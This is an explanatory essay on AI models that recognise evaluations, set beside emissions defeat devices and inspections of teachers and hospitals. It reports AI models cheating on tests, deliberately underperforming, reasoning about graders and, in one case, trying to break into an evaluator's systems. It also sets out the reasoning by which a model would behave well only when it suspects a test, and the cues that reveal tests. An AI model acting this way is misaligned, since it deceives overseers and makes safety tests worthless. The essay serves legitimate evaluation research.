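| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

These are minimum figures, because AISI used another AI model to find the attempts and it may have missed some. With 475 runs, each rate has a standard error of 1 to 2 percentage points, so the ranking of models with similar rates is unreliable. AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it cheated, and thinks that the details of its training matter more. That would fit the arithmetic of *G* and *T*. If training rewards a model whenever it passes an automatic check, a shortcut that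 passes gets the same reward as a real solution, and may be easier to find.

The rates count attempts, so they don't measure how much cheating raised the scores. AISI's staff read the records of its published evaluations by hand, and as far as they know, those results include no successful cheating. This kind of review takes time and doesn't always make a test's results reliable. AISI reports that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

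Asking the models was not a reliable alternative, because they did not consistently admit to trying to cheat and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention it, and some models considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. In one test, which was impossible to solve because AISI had set it up wrongly, a model tried to get into the institute's evaluation systems from outside and set off a security alert. It did no damage, but AISI says the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems.

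## Machines and people that behave differently under inspection

Carmakers could prepare a car to do well in the official fuel test without the car reacting to the test. Some systems, however, detect signs that a test is under way, behave better until it ends, and then return to their usual behaviour. This is active detection, which requires only a way to distinguish test from use and a way to change behaviour in response.

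The best-documented examples are defeat devices in vehicles. American law defines a defeat device as a part or a piece of software that makes emission controls less effective in conditions a driver can reasonably expect to meet. It makes exceptions for starting the engine, for emergency vehicles, for preventing damage or accidents, and for conditions that the official test largely covers.

### How Volkswagen's software recognised the test

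An American emissions test takes place on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. In the main test cycle, the car follows a fixed pattern of speeds for 1,877 seconds, with frequent stops, and covers 17.8 kilometres at an average of 34 km/h. The authorities publish the pattern so that any laboratory can repeat the test and get comparable results, but the manufacturer then also knows exactly how the car will move during the test.

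Volkswagen had a strong reason to use that knowledge. Diesel engines produce soot and nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. Feeding some of the exhaust back into the engine reduces nitrogen oxides but produces more soot, which puts more load on the soot filter. The United States cut its limit on nitrogen oxides by more than 90% starting with model year 2007 (Yacobucci, 2015, *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*). Volkswagen admitted in its plea agreement with the Justice Department that supervisors in engine development had realised they could not design a diesel engine that would both meet the new limit and attract enough American customers.

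In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues (2017) analysed the software in the engine control unit to work out how the cars detected a test. They got copies of it from Volkswagen's website for repair shops and from car enthusiasts who modify their engines. They also found technical documents, apparently from Bosch, which makes the unit. The test detector appears in these documents as an "acoustic condition".

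When the engine started, the software checked the air pressure and the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil. One version accepted any temperature from −50 to 140 °C, so almost every start qualified and the car began in test mode. The software then compared the distance driven with the time elapsed. For each test cycle, it stored two curves showing the least and greatest distance a car on that cycle could have covered at each moment. If the car strayed outside them, the software ruled out that cycle for the rest of the trip. Once it had ruled out every stored cycle, it switched to the settings for ordinary driving. A driver who spent the first ten minutes in a traffic jam would probably have covered too little distance for any of the tests.

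The detector became more elaborate over the years. The earliest versions had no distance curves, but later ones had five pairs in 2007, seven in 2009 and ten in a version from December 2014. Some of the later pairs were very loose, and one fitted ten different official tests. Curves that loose will also fit much ordinary driving, which would leave the car in test mode when nobody was testing it. Four versions from about that time added a steering check to three of the pairs. If the driver turned the steering wheel more than 20° from the centre for over a second, the software ruled out a test, because a car on rollers does not turn corners.

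The detector's result changed settings throughout the engine, including how much fuel it injected and how much exhaust it recirculated. The Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* (2017) calls the two sets of settings "dyno mode" and "street mode".

Contag and colleagues also wrote a program that searches engine software for pairs of distance curves and compares them with known test cycles. They ran it on 963 copies of Volkswagen software and could analyse 924, of which 406 (44%) contained the detector. In 333 of these, at least one pair of curves was switched on. The researchers used whatever copies they could get, so the 44% does not estimate the share of Volkswagen's cars that had the device. The search took less than two minutes per copy on average, but it finds only devices that work like Volkswagen's.

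A much simpler device, a timer, can do the same job. Contag and colleagues read the software of a Fiat 500X by hand and found that it cleaned the car's nitrogen oxide trap less often once the engine had run for 26 minutes and 40 seconds. The European laboratory test of the time lasted about 20 minutes, so it would have ended before the change. Fiat Chrysler had said that its diesel cars had no mechanism for detecting a laboratory test. That may have been true in a narrow sense, because a timer measures only elapsed time.

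### From a discrepancy to an admission

In the United States, carmakers have to retest cars after production, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tests a few dozen more each year in its own laboratory. Yacobucci reports that neither programme indicated a problem with the Volkswagens.

The first strong evidence came from engineers at West Virginia University, whom the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT) had hired to measure diesel emissions on the road. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, fitted three cars with portable equipment and drove them on five routes in and around Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco, including motorways, city streets and a mountain road. California's regulator also tested two of the cars, both Volkswagens, in its laboratory. The limit for nitrogen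 oxides was about 0.043 grams per kilometre.

| Car | Laboratory | Road |
|---|---|---|
| A (Volkswagen) | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B (Volkswagen) | 0.016 g/km, over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C (BMW) | not part of this comparison | at or below the limit, except about 10 times in the mountains |

Some innocent explanations were easy to reject. The engineers had checked the cars for faults and found none. A cold engine usually emits more, but only the laboratory test included a cold start, so emissions should have been lower on the road. Car C, a diesel, met the limit on most of the routes, so a diesel could meet it there.

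Other explanations remained possible. Car B also made a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State. Its emissions averaged six times the limit but met it on flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h. A regulator could have concluded that the car had weak emission controls that worked poorly on hills and in traffic. Thompson and colleagues drew conclusions only about the three cars they had tested.

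California's regulator and the EPA then tested the cars themselves and asked Volkswagen increasingly specific questions. According to the Justice Department, employees kept the software secret for more than 18 months by presenting data and explanations that made the problem look mechanical. Volkswagen also offered a recall that it said would fix the emissions. In 2014 it had begun installing the steering-wheel check in cars already on the road, in an update it described to regulators as an improvement.

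Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that some of its cars contained defeat devices, after regulators demanded an explanation. The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* put the number of cars at about 482,000 and their emissions at up to 40 times the limit. The authorities later added cars with larger engines, which raised the total to about 590,000. In 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and to pay a $2.8 billion criminal fine and $1.5 billion in civil settlements.

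The road tests revealed the discrepancy but not its cause. The company confessed only after repeated questioning, and Contag and colleagues published their account of the mechanism after that.

### A formula for detection

We can calculate how much a system's ability to detect tests distorts their results. Suppose a system behaves badly at a rate *g* when it treats a situation as a test, and at a higher rate *b* when it doesn't. It treats a share *d* of tests and a share *e* of real use as tests. We assume for now that tests and real use contain the same mix of situations.

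In a share *d* of the tests, the system behaves badly at the rate *g*. In the remaining 1 − *d*, it behaves badly at the rate *b*. The same reasoning applies to use, with *e* in place of *d*:

*R*(test) = *dg* + (1 − *d*)*b*

*R*(use) = *eg* + (1 − *e*)*b*

Subtracting the first line from the second gives

*R*(use) − *R*(test) = (*d* − *e*)(*b* − *g*)

So the test is misleading only if the system can tell tests from use better than chance and behaves differently as a result. The gap is zero if *d* equals *e*, because the system can't distinguish the two, or if *b* equals *g*, however good the detector is. The formula works for averages as well as rates, so *g* and *b* can be measured in grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre.

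Take a system that misbehaves 1% of the time when it treats a situation as a test and 20% of the time otherwise. It recognises 90% of tests and mistakes 5% of real use for a test. The test will then show

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%

while the rate in use is

0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 20% = 19.05%

The table shows what happens to the test result if the testers make their tests harder to recognise and the system stays the same.

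| Share of tests recognised | Test result | Rate in use | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% | 19.05% | 18.05 |
| 90% | 2.9% | 19.05% | 16.15 |
| 50% | 10.5% | 19.05% | 8.55 |
| 5% | 19.05% | 19.05% | 0 |

Running more tests of the same kind doesn't change *d*, so it doesn't narrow the gap. With 1,000 tests, the 95% confidence interval around the result of 2.9% runs from about 1.9% to 3.9%. With 100,000 tests, it runs from about 2.8% to 3.0%. The testers are then much more certain of a figure that is less than a sixth of the rate in use. The EPA's routine tests had the same weakness, because a thousand more cars on the same rollers would have followed the same speed pattern and stayed in test mode.

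A run of tests without failures is no safer a guide to behaviour in use. Suppose the system recognises 99% of tests and never misbehaves in those. If *b* is still 20%, it will misbehave in 0.2% of all tests and has about a 14% chance of passing 1,000 in a row. The testers would then put the failure rate at no more than 0.3%, using the 3/*n* rule. If the system mistakes 5% of use for a test, its actual failure rate in use is 19%.

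The test result also can't show that anything is wrong, because it is one number that depends on three unknowns. The result will be 2.9% for a system that misbehaves 2.9% of the time everywhere, and also for one that recognises every test, misbehaves in 2.9% of them and misbehaves constantly in use.

The individual failures may be more informative than the overall score. In 1,000 tests, the system with *d* at 90% recognises 900 as tests and misbehaves in about nine of them. It fails to recognise the other 100 and misbehaves in about 20 of them. So about 20 of the 29 failures come from the 100 tests in which it behaved as it does in use. Evaluators will learn more by finding out what was different about those tests than by averaging them with the rest.

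The designer of a detector usually wants *d* to be high and *e* to be low, because behaving well has drawbacks. Volkswagen's detector kept *d* high by treating every trip as a test until it could rule that out, so the cars also began ordinary trips in test mode. In about 2012 parts began to fail in some of the cars, and the engineers suspected that the extra strain of test mode was the cause. According to the Justice Department, they revised the software in 2014 so that the car started in street mode and switched only when it detected a test. That would have reduced *e*, at the risk of missing the beginning of a test.

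Testers can exploit this by adding cycles that look more like ordinary driving. To keep *d* high, a detector then has to accept more patterns, so it mistakes more ordinary driving for a test. In the limit, the system can pass only by behaving well all the time. Volkswagen's steering check avoided this trade-off because it used a clue that no speed pattern could remove.

### Detection without an intention to deceive

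The formula applies whenever behaviour varies with a condition that is more common in tests than in use, whatever the reason for the variation.

From 1991 to 1995, General Motors sold Cadillacs with an engine-stalling problem. The company dealt with it by making the engine burn a richer mixture of fuel and air whenever the air conditioning was on, which pushed carbon monoxide emissions over the limit. Official tests took place with the air conditioning off. Contag and colleagues describe the change as a response to a real fault that still worked as a defeat device. Every test met the condition for clean running, so *d* was 1, and *e* was the share of driving done with the air conditioning off. General Motors paid an $11 million fine and had to recall the cars.

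In 1998 seven makers of heavy-duty diesel engines, including Caterpillar, Cummins and Volvo, settled a much larger case. Truckinginfo's *Engine Manufacturers to Pay $83.4 Million in EPA Fines* explains that the official test imitated stop-and-go city driving. The EPA alleged that the makers had programmed 1.3 million engines, some sold as early as 1988, to save fuel at highway speeds in a way that raised emissions. For a lorry that spends 80% of its running time at highway speeds, *d* would be 1 and *e* about 0.2. The companies agreed to spend more than a billion dollars in total, and the Justice Department expected the settlement to prevent 75 million tons of nitrogen oxide emissions.

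The companies denied breaking the law. Transport Topics' *'EPA Betrayed Us'* reports that they felt betrayed by the agency, which they said had known about the test problem. An engine that saves fuel on the highway is a sensible product, and an engineer could design one without thinking about the test. Whether these engineers did so mattered a great deal legally, but it did not affect the emissions or how badly the test predicted them.

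Many European carmakers gave a similar defence after 2015. They didn't deny that their cars reduced emission controls in some conditions, but claimed that the law allowed it, for instance to protect the engine. The British, French and German governments tested almost 150 diesel models outside the laboratory. According to an article from University of Michigan LSA, about 90% exceeded the nitrogen oxide limit they had met in the laboratory, and average emissions were more than six times the limit. Bernard, Muncrief and colleagues (2017), in *Post-Dieselgate governments' testing campaign in Europe and defeat-device screening techniques*, reported that no attempt to have these reductions in emission control declared illegal had yet succeeded. The EU's Court of Justice later took a stricter view of controls that work fully only within a narrow range of temperatures.

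Knowing whether the behaviour was intended helps predict what happens after testers improve the test. A fix for engine stalling that takes effect only when the air conditioning is on will still work that way next year, so a single test with the air conditioning on will expose it for good. Volkswagen changed its test-detection software while regulators were looking for the cause of its cars' excess emissions. Testers facing deliberate evasion must therefore expect changes in the signals used to recognise a test.

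### Emission tests on the road

In the late 1990s, the West Virginia laboratory that later exposed Volkswagen developed a mobile system for measuring emissions from heavy-duty diesel engines. By the time of the Volkswagen study, the equipment was the size of a couple of shoe boxes, according to WVU Today, and engineers could run it from a small generator or a battery pack. This made it practical to measure a car's emissions in traffic.

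Since September 2017 the EU has required new types of car to pass a test on public roads, called the real driving emissions test, as well as the laboratory test. This requirement has applied to all new cars since September 2019. The traffic and the driver vary from trip to trip, so software can't detect the road test by matching the journey to a stored speed pattern.

The United States took a different route. A week after it accused Volkswagen, the EPA announced that it would start to screen for defeat devices and told manufacturers to expect additional tests. American rules also require manufacturers to list every device that alters the emission controls, state the conditions it senses and justify it. ICCT (2016) identified this requirement as an important difference from the European rules, which defined a defeat device in almost the same way. The requirement makes concealment an offence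 in itself, but it depends on manufacturers' honesty, and Volkswagen had signed declarations for its cars too.

A road test is also valid only within certain ranges of temperature, altitude and driving style, and software can sense many of these. A car could run cleanly inside the permitted ranges but not outside them, so *d* would still be close to 1. Bernard and colleagues therefore argued that testers would have to keep measuring cars outside the official conditions.

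They demonstrated how to do this on a diesel car that met the latest European standard, which limits nitrogen oxides to 80 milligrams per kilometre. The car stayed within the limit in the standard laboratory test from a cold start, and cooling the laboratory to 14 °C made no difference. When the engineers repeated the test with the air conditioning on, emissions rose to about 50% above the limit. On a track, in mixed city, country and motorway driving, the car emitted 325 milligrams per kilometre, about four times the limit.

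The largest effect came from two changes that should have had little effect. The engineers let the engine idle after a test instead of switching it off, then ran the same cycle again with the speed raised by 2 km/h. Emissions rose to more than six times the limit, 14 times as high as in a hot test that began with the engine off. The slightly higher speed could explain a small increase in emissions from the engine itself, but the efficiency of the exhaust-cleaning system had also dropped abnormally, to less than 30%. Bernard and colleagues found no substantial reason for this behaviour.

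ICCT's *Catching defeat devices* (2019) turned this approach into a seven-step procedure and tried it on two Mercedes-Benz cars. The results suggested that the emission controls weakened when the air was colder than about 12 °C, at certain engine temperatures, and after the engine had run for some time or distance. The effects seemed to add up, and in the worst combination emissions reached 20 times the limit. These triggers are only suspected, because the researchers measured the exhaust and did not read the software. But changing one condition at a time let them narrow down the possible triggers, which a single road trip can't do.

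### Teachers and hospital staff

People can notice an inspector without special equipment, and they may not realize that they behave differently in front of one. This is why inspectors often arrive unannounced.

Washington, D.C., sends observers into classrooms to score teachers, and the scores can lead to a bonus or a dismissal. The visits are unannounced, but each must fall within a set period, so teachers know roughly when to expect one. In *Enacting the Rubric*, Phipps and Wiseman (2021) used chance differences in the timing of visits to compare periods when a visit was more or less likely, and found that teachers performed better when one was more likely. Teachers also improved after being evaluated, so they seem to have learned something from the evaluations as well as responding to the chance of a visit.

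Uncertainty about the visit raises *e* in the formula. A teacher who doesn't know which lesson an observer will attend has to treat many ordinary lessons as if they were being observed. That makes the test more accurate and improves the behaviour it is meant to measure. In the earlier example, raising *e* from 5% to 50% would cut the rate of bad behaviour in use from 19.05% to 10.5%. The benefit lasts only as long as a visit remains possible, so scores from these visits will still slightly overstate the quality of lessons in the rest of the year.

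Hospital inspections are unannounced, but staff know they are being watched once the inspectors arrive. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, sends a team every 18 to 36 months to watch staff at work for a week. Harvard Medical School's *Under Scrutiny* describes a study, led by Michael Barnett, of whether patients did better in those weeks. The study covered 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012 and compared older patients admitted during an inspection with those admitted in the three weeks before and after. The two groups were similar in age, sex and reasons for admission.

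| Deaths within 30 days of admission | Inspection weeks | Other weeks | Adjusted difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hospitals | 7.03% | 7.21% | −0.12 (−0.22 to −0.01) |
| Major teaching hospitals | 5.93% | 6.41% | −0.38 (−0.74 to −0.03) |

Both intervals come close to zero, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. To check whether the drop in deaths was due to chance, the researchers assigned the hospitals random inspection dates 1,000 times, and the real drop was larger than 99.5% of the resulting changes. If the estimate for all hospitals is right, about 290 fewer patients died among the 244,787 admitted during inspections. Nobody knows what the staff did differently. Rates of a common hospital infection and several other measures of safety did not change significantly, and the researchers suggest that doctors and nurses may have been more attentive.

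Hospital staff can easily tell an inspection week from an ordinary one, so *d* is close to 1 and *e* close to 0, much as they were for Volkswagen's cars. Yet the death rate in an inspection week is a fairly good guide to the rate in other weeks, because *b* and *g* are nearly the same. An inspector's presence doesn't change whether most patients live or die. The Volkswagens, by contrast, emitted tens of times as much on the road as in the laboratory. For an AI model that can recognise an evaluation, the size of the error likewise depends on how differently it behaves when it doesn't detect one.

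## AI models that judge whether they are being tested

Researchers use the term evaluation awareness for a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being evaluated. A model can acquire this ability without anyone intending it, because the text it learns from includes benchmarks and articles about testing AI, and because much of its later training consists of graded tasks. Volkswagen's engineers, by contrast, had to write the software that recognised an emissions test. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* treats evaluation awareness as a threat to external validity in Campbell's sense.

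### How often models suspect a test

In 2025, Needham and colleagues made one of the first large measurements of how well AI models can tell tests from real use. According to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, they showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts, half from tests and half from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83. It scored 0.95 on transcripts of agents using tools, where two human reviewers scored 0.996. On ordinary chats, the best models scored between 0.71 and 0.77, and the reviewers scored 0.81.

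Some models cited odd formatting or synthetic-looking web pages as signs of a test, and a few named the benchmark. All of them guessed "test" too often. This error can be useful in safety testing, because a model that always suspects a test has no reason to behave worse in real use.

Those models are now old. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This figure isn't comparable with Needham's scores, because considering a possibility is weaker than concluding that it is true. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models in a few months.

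Stronger models are better at noticing inconsistent tool replies, invented data, and obstacles that look designed to provoke a particular reaction. OpenAI warns that test environments that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Tests built from real conversations are harder to recognize. According to *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, models think they are being tested about as often in these tests as in real use, but an inconsistent simulated tool can still reveal the test.

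### Three ways to measure awareness

The usual method is to have a second AI model read the first model's written reasoning and flag any mention of a test. This gives a lower bound on how often the first model recognises a test, because it can do so without mentioning it. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite a comparison by AISI in which this bound moved in the wrong direction.

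| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned an evaluation unprompted | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Identified an evaluation when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |

Someone who saw only the first row would conclude that awareness had fallen by about four fifths. Similarly, *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found almost no stated awareness in most open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), but this does not show how often they recognised a test without saying so.

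Asking the model directly, as in the second row, measures whether it can recognise a test once someone raises the subject. The question may reveal the answer, as it did for some of the models in Needham's study. The result is therefore roughly an upper bound on how often the model recognised the test while working, provided it answers honestly, which it may not. OpenAI published an example in which its o3 model gave the wrong answer when asked whether a question was part of how developers oversee it.

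The third method looks inside the model. A linear probe is a simple formula, fitted to examples, that tries to tell from a model's internal activity whether it is treating the situation as a test. Suppose the model is aware in a share *a* of cases, and the probe flags a share *s* of those and a share *q* of the rest. The share it flags overall is

*F* = *as* + (1 − *a*)*q*

and solving for *a* gives

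*a* = (*F* − *q*) / (*s* − *q*)

A probe for test awareness might flag 30% of cases. If it flags 60% of the cases in which the model recognises the test and 10% of those in which it doesn't, the model is aware in 40% of all cases. If those rates are 90% and 25%, the model is aware in only about 8%. To measure these rates, researchers need cases in which they already know whether the model recognised the test, and they normally have none.

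Donnelly and colleagues trained an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-27B, on about 164,000 fictional documents describing AI models that add a section sign (§) to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained it to stop mentioning evaluations or the sign in its reasoning. The resulting model put the sign on 99.7% of its answers to a standard multiple-choice benchmark and on 14.8% of its answers in real users' conversations. They tried to predict the sign from the model's internal activity using ten linear probes, 22 readouts of another kind, and a method in which a copy of the model answers questions about that activity. None predicted the sign reliably, and they didn't consistently beat chance.

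That is a discouraging result in an easy setting, since this model relied on conspicuous clues such as the form of an exam question. But the result may slightly understate how well the probes can work, because the researchers fitted them to the original model, and the extra training could have changed how the model internally represents a test.

In Anthropic's automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, an AI investigator examined the model's internal activity in each transcript, and an AI judge scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of being tested shaped an actual choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. This measure leaves out cases where the model recognised the test but its choices did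 not change, so it too is a lower bound on awareness, if the internal readings are right. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic said very little about which way awareness had changed the model's behaviour, or by how much.

### Why training encourages thinking about the grader

Reinforcement learning makes reasoning more common if it tends to come before rewarded answers. A grader, often a program or another model, assigns the rewards. Thinking about the grader can help a model earn them whenever the grader checks something slightly different from what the task asks for.

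Even a small advantage adds up. Suppose a model thinks about the grader in 2% of its attempts, and that those attempts pass 70% of the time while the rest pass 60% of the time. Suppose also that after each round of training, the mix of attempts matches the mix among those that passed. The odds that the model thinks about the grader then grow by a factor of 70/60 each round, so after *n* rounds they are

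(0.02 / 0.98) × (7/6)ⁿ

After 17 rounds, the model thinks about the grader in about 22% of attempts, although nobody has rewarded it for doing so. Real training is much messier, but the same kind of selection could happen there.

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), from OpenAI, reports a rise of about that size in o3 during a stretch of training that aimed only at ability and came before any safety training. In alignment tests, the share of runs in which the model wrote that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, even though this training contained no alignment tasks. Longer reasoning alone does not explain the rise, because in one test the model's reasoning about oversight increased while the length of its reasoning stayed about the same.

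OpenAI uses the broader term "metagaming" for a model's reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee its work, whether or not the model has decided that it is in a test. The term comes from tabletop games, where it describes players who use knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. A metagaming model can be wrong about what the grader wants. Metagaming was hard to measure because o3 came to use words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever it thought was checking its work, and the researchers found these words only after a lot of manual reading.

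Later alignment training didn't reliably remove metagaming. The table compares o3 at the end of the ability-focused training with the version that OpenAI released.

| Test | Metagaming before | Metagaming at release | Misaligned actions before | Misaligned actions at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding task that can't be done | 62.1% | 58.3% | | |
| Questions where a high score has bad consequences for the model | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
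| Pressure to falsify a log | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |

The last row may show a success, but OpenAI couldn't tell whether the model had come to behave well for the intended reasons or had just stopped writing down its metagaming. Training a model directly against such reasoning risks making the model better at hiding it. According to an OpenAI statement quoted in a comment on *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, reasoning about reward also increased when OpenAI gave more capability training to models that had already had safety training, though OpenAI had not looked into this in depth.

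Metagaming was rare in real use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of OpenAI's internal coding conversations and about 0.03% of replies in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. The two rates come from different models, but both are thousands of times lower than the rates of around 60% in the coding test.

An experiment at Anthropic shows that training can lead a model to behave badly when it expects to be graded. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes how, in August 2026, Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find. Many were faulty or impossible, so cheating was often the way to score. The model came to cheat readily on benchmarks, but it refused, as ordinary Claude does, when a user asked for help with a terrorist plot. The researchers could get it to go along with such requests by adding a prompt that said it would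 be graded and making a grader clearly visible.

Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, argues more generally that current training produces models that aim for high scores, and that penalising them for cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly (Christiano and Wiblin 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). The Anthropic experiment fits the first claim well, but it used deliberately bad tasks, so it doesn't show how strong the effect is in a released model.

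### A reason to behave well only under test

A model whose only aim is a high score will behave well in a test if the grader rewards good behaviour. The theoretical worry about deliberate deception instead concerns a model with a lasting aim that its developers don't share and that it can pursue only after release. If its behaviour in a test reveals this aim, the developers will probably retrain the model or not release it.

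Let *p* be the probability that the model assigns to being in a test, *G* what it would gain by acting on its aim in real use, and *L* what it would lose if it did so in a test and the developers noticed. Acting on the aim is worthwhile only if

(1 − *p*)*G* > *pL*

which is the same as

*p* < *G* / (*G* + *L*)

If a model would lose nine times as much by misbehaving in a test (*L*) as it would gain by misbehaving in use (*G*), it will misbehave only when it thinks the chance of a test (*p*) is below 10%. A model that knows tests are common but can't tell them from use would behave well everywhere. As it gets better at telling them apart, *p* drops below 10% in more of its real work, and it misbehaves there. Its test results stay perfect, the same as those of a model with no aim to misbehave.

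The argument requires the model to have an aim beyond the current task, understand what developers do with test results, and be able to act on that understanding consistently. A model could meet the last two conditions without the first. OpenAI worries about a less dramatic case, in which a model behaves well mainly because it believes someone is monitoring it. Such a model might misbehave when working for a customer whose data are too sensitive to keep, because it would infer that nobody was likely to log its actions.

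The same reasoning can lead a model to do badly on purpose. This is called sandbagging, and it makes a test understate the model's abilities. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 risk report considers several causes. People could instruct a model to underperform on a test of dangerous abilities, or the model might do so on its own to improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces. A model that could answer 70% of the questions in such a test, but deliberately failed a tenth of those, would score 63%. Developers who required extra safeguards only for scores of 65% or more would then leave those safeguards out.

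The second row of the table on o3 comes from a test for sandbagging. The model learned that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment, and the released version of o3 deliberately underperformed in 10.8% of samples. OpenAI thinks the consequences for the model were at least part of the reason. In another version of the test, scoring *below* the threshold blocked deployment. Over the ability-focused training, the model's reasoning about the evaluation increased significantly only in the test version that gave it a reason to fail. The model was told about an evaluation in both versions, which suggests that the incentive mattered more than that information. The result doesn't show that o3 had a lasting aim, because the test itself presented the consequences.

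### Does awareness change behaviour?

The evidence is mixed, partly because researchers have measured different things. Schoen and colleagues (2025) edited the written reasoning of models related to o3. Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, OpenAI's partner in that work, says in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) that removing evaluation awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and inserting it reduced that behaviour. If that holds generally, tests make models look safer than they are. He also says that some of the alignment training in the study at least doubled evaluation awareness, so part of the training's apparent benefit could have come from models getting better at recognising tests.

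Donnelly and colleagues summarise several other studies. Aranguri and Bloom (2026) found that models that state awareness of being tested often behave more safely. This correlation alone is weak evidence that awareness causes safer behaviour, because a careful model may be more likely both to notice a test and to refuse a harmful request. Knecht and colleagues (2026) inserted and removed statements of awareness in the reasoning of open-weight models, as Schoen and colleagues had done with OpenAI's models, and found at most small effects on the answers. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) altered models' internal activity instead of their written reasoning, and found effects that differed in size and direction from model to model.

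These results are compatible if awareness matters in some models and tasks but not in others. They are also compatible if a model's written sentence about a test is often only a by-product of recognising it, so that deleting the sentence leaves the recognition in place. Anthropic has some evidence that awareness affects behaviour independently of the text. A system card quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* describes how Anthropic's researchers suppressed an internal signal that distinguishes testing from conversation. The model then misbehaved moderately more and mentioned evaluations less. Suppressing other awareness signals, or random ones, had much smaller effects, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation.

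Even closely related versions of a model can respond differently to being told that they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line cut cheating by Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%, but cheating by Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 still cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the difference is real, developers can infer little about a new model from a study that found no effect in the previous one.

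Studies that treat awareness as one quantity can also miss effects that cancel out. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* distinguishes between models expressing the belief that a test measures their ability to follow instructions and the belief that it probes their limits. The open-weight model Qwen3-32B had compliance rates 24 to 46 percentage points higher when it expressed the first belief than when it expressed the second. For example, a model might comply with 50% of dubious requests when it suspects nothing, 65% when it thinks the test is about ability, and 35% when it thinks the test is about safety. If it makes each guess equally often, its average compliance when it suspects a test is also 50%, so awareness appears to have no effect.

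### Models that did worse in the test

The best direct comparison of test and use is *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026). It covers long tasks in which an AI agent comes across a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide what to do. One of OpenAI's safety tests measures whether agents respect warnings. Hsu and Arnesen compared six models' results on this test with similar decisions in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

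Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that six models' success rates were 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower in safety tests than in real use, although most people would expect models to behave better when tested. The models' written reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of cases in real use.

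Success depended heavily on what a model thought the test was for.

| What the model took the test to measure | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Respecting warnings (correct) | 61.3% |
| Resisting injected instructions (wrong) | 22.8% |
| All attempts | 46.1% |

An injected instruction is one that an attacker hides in material the model reads, such as a web page or a file, to get the model to obey it. A model should ignore injected instructions but obey genuine warnings, which may appear in the same kind of file. A model that mistakes a genuine warning for a planted attack will disregard it and judge that it has passed a test. Models already had difficulty guessing the purpose of a test in 2025, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified it in its own words in nearly half of cases, according to The Decoder.

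Confusing tasks might produce both wrong guesses and poor decisions, so the success rates in the table don't prove that the guesses caused the failures. Hsu and Arnesen therefore ran an experiment. Telling the agents only that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling them the correct purpose raised their success substantially, and telling them the wrong one lowered it. This is good evidence that beliefs about the purpose can change behaviour, and that just knowing it is a test often does not.

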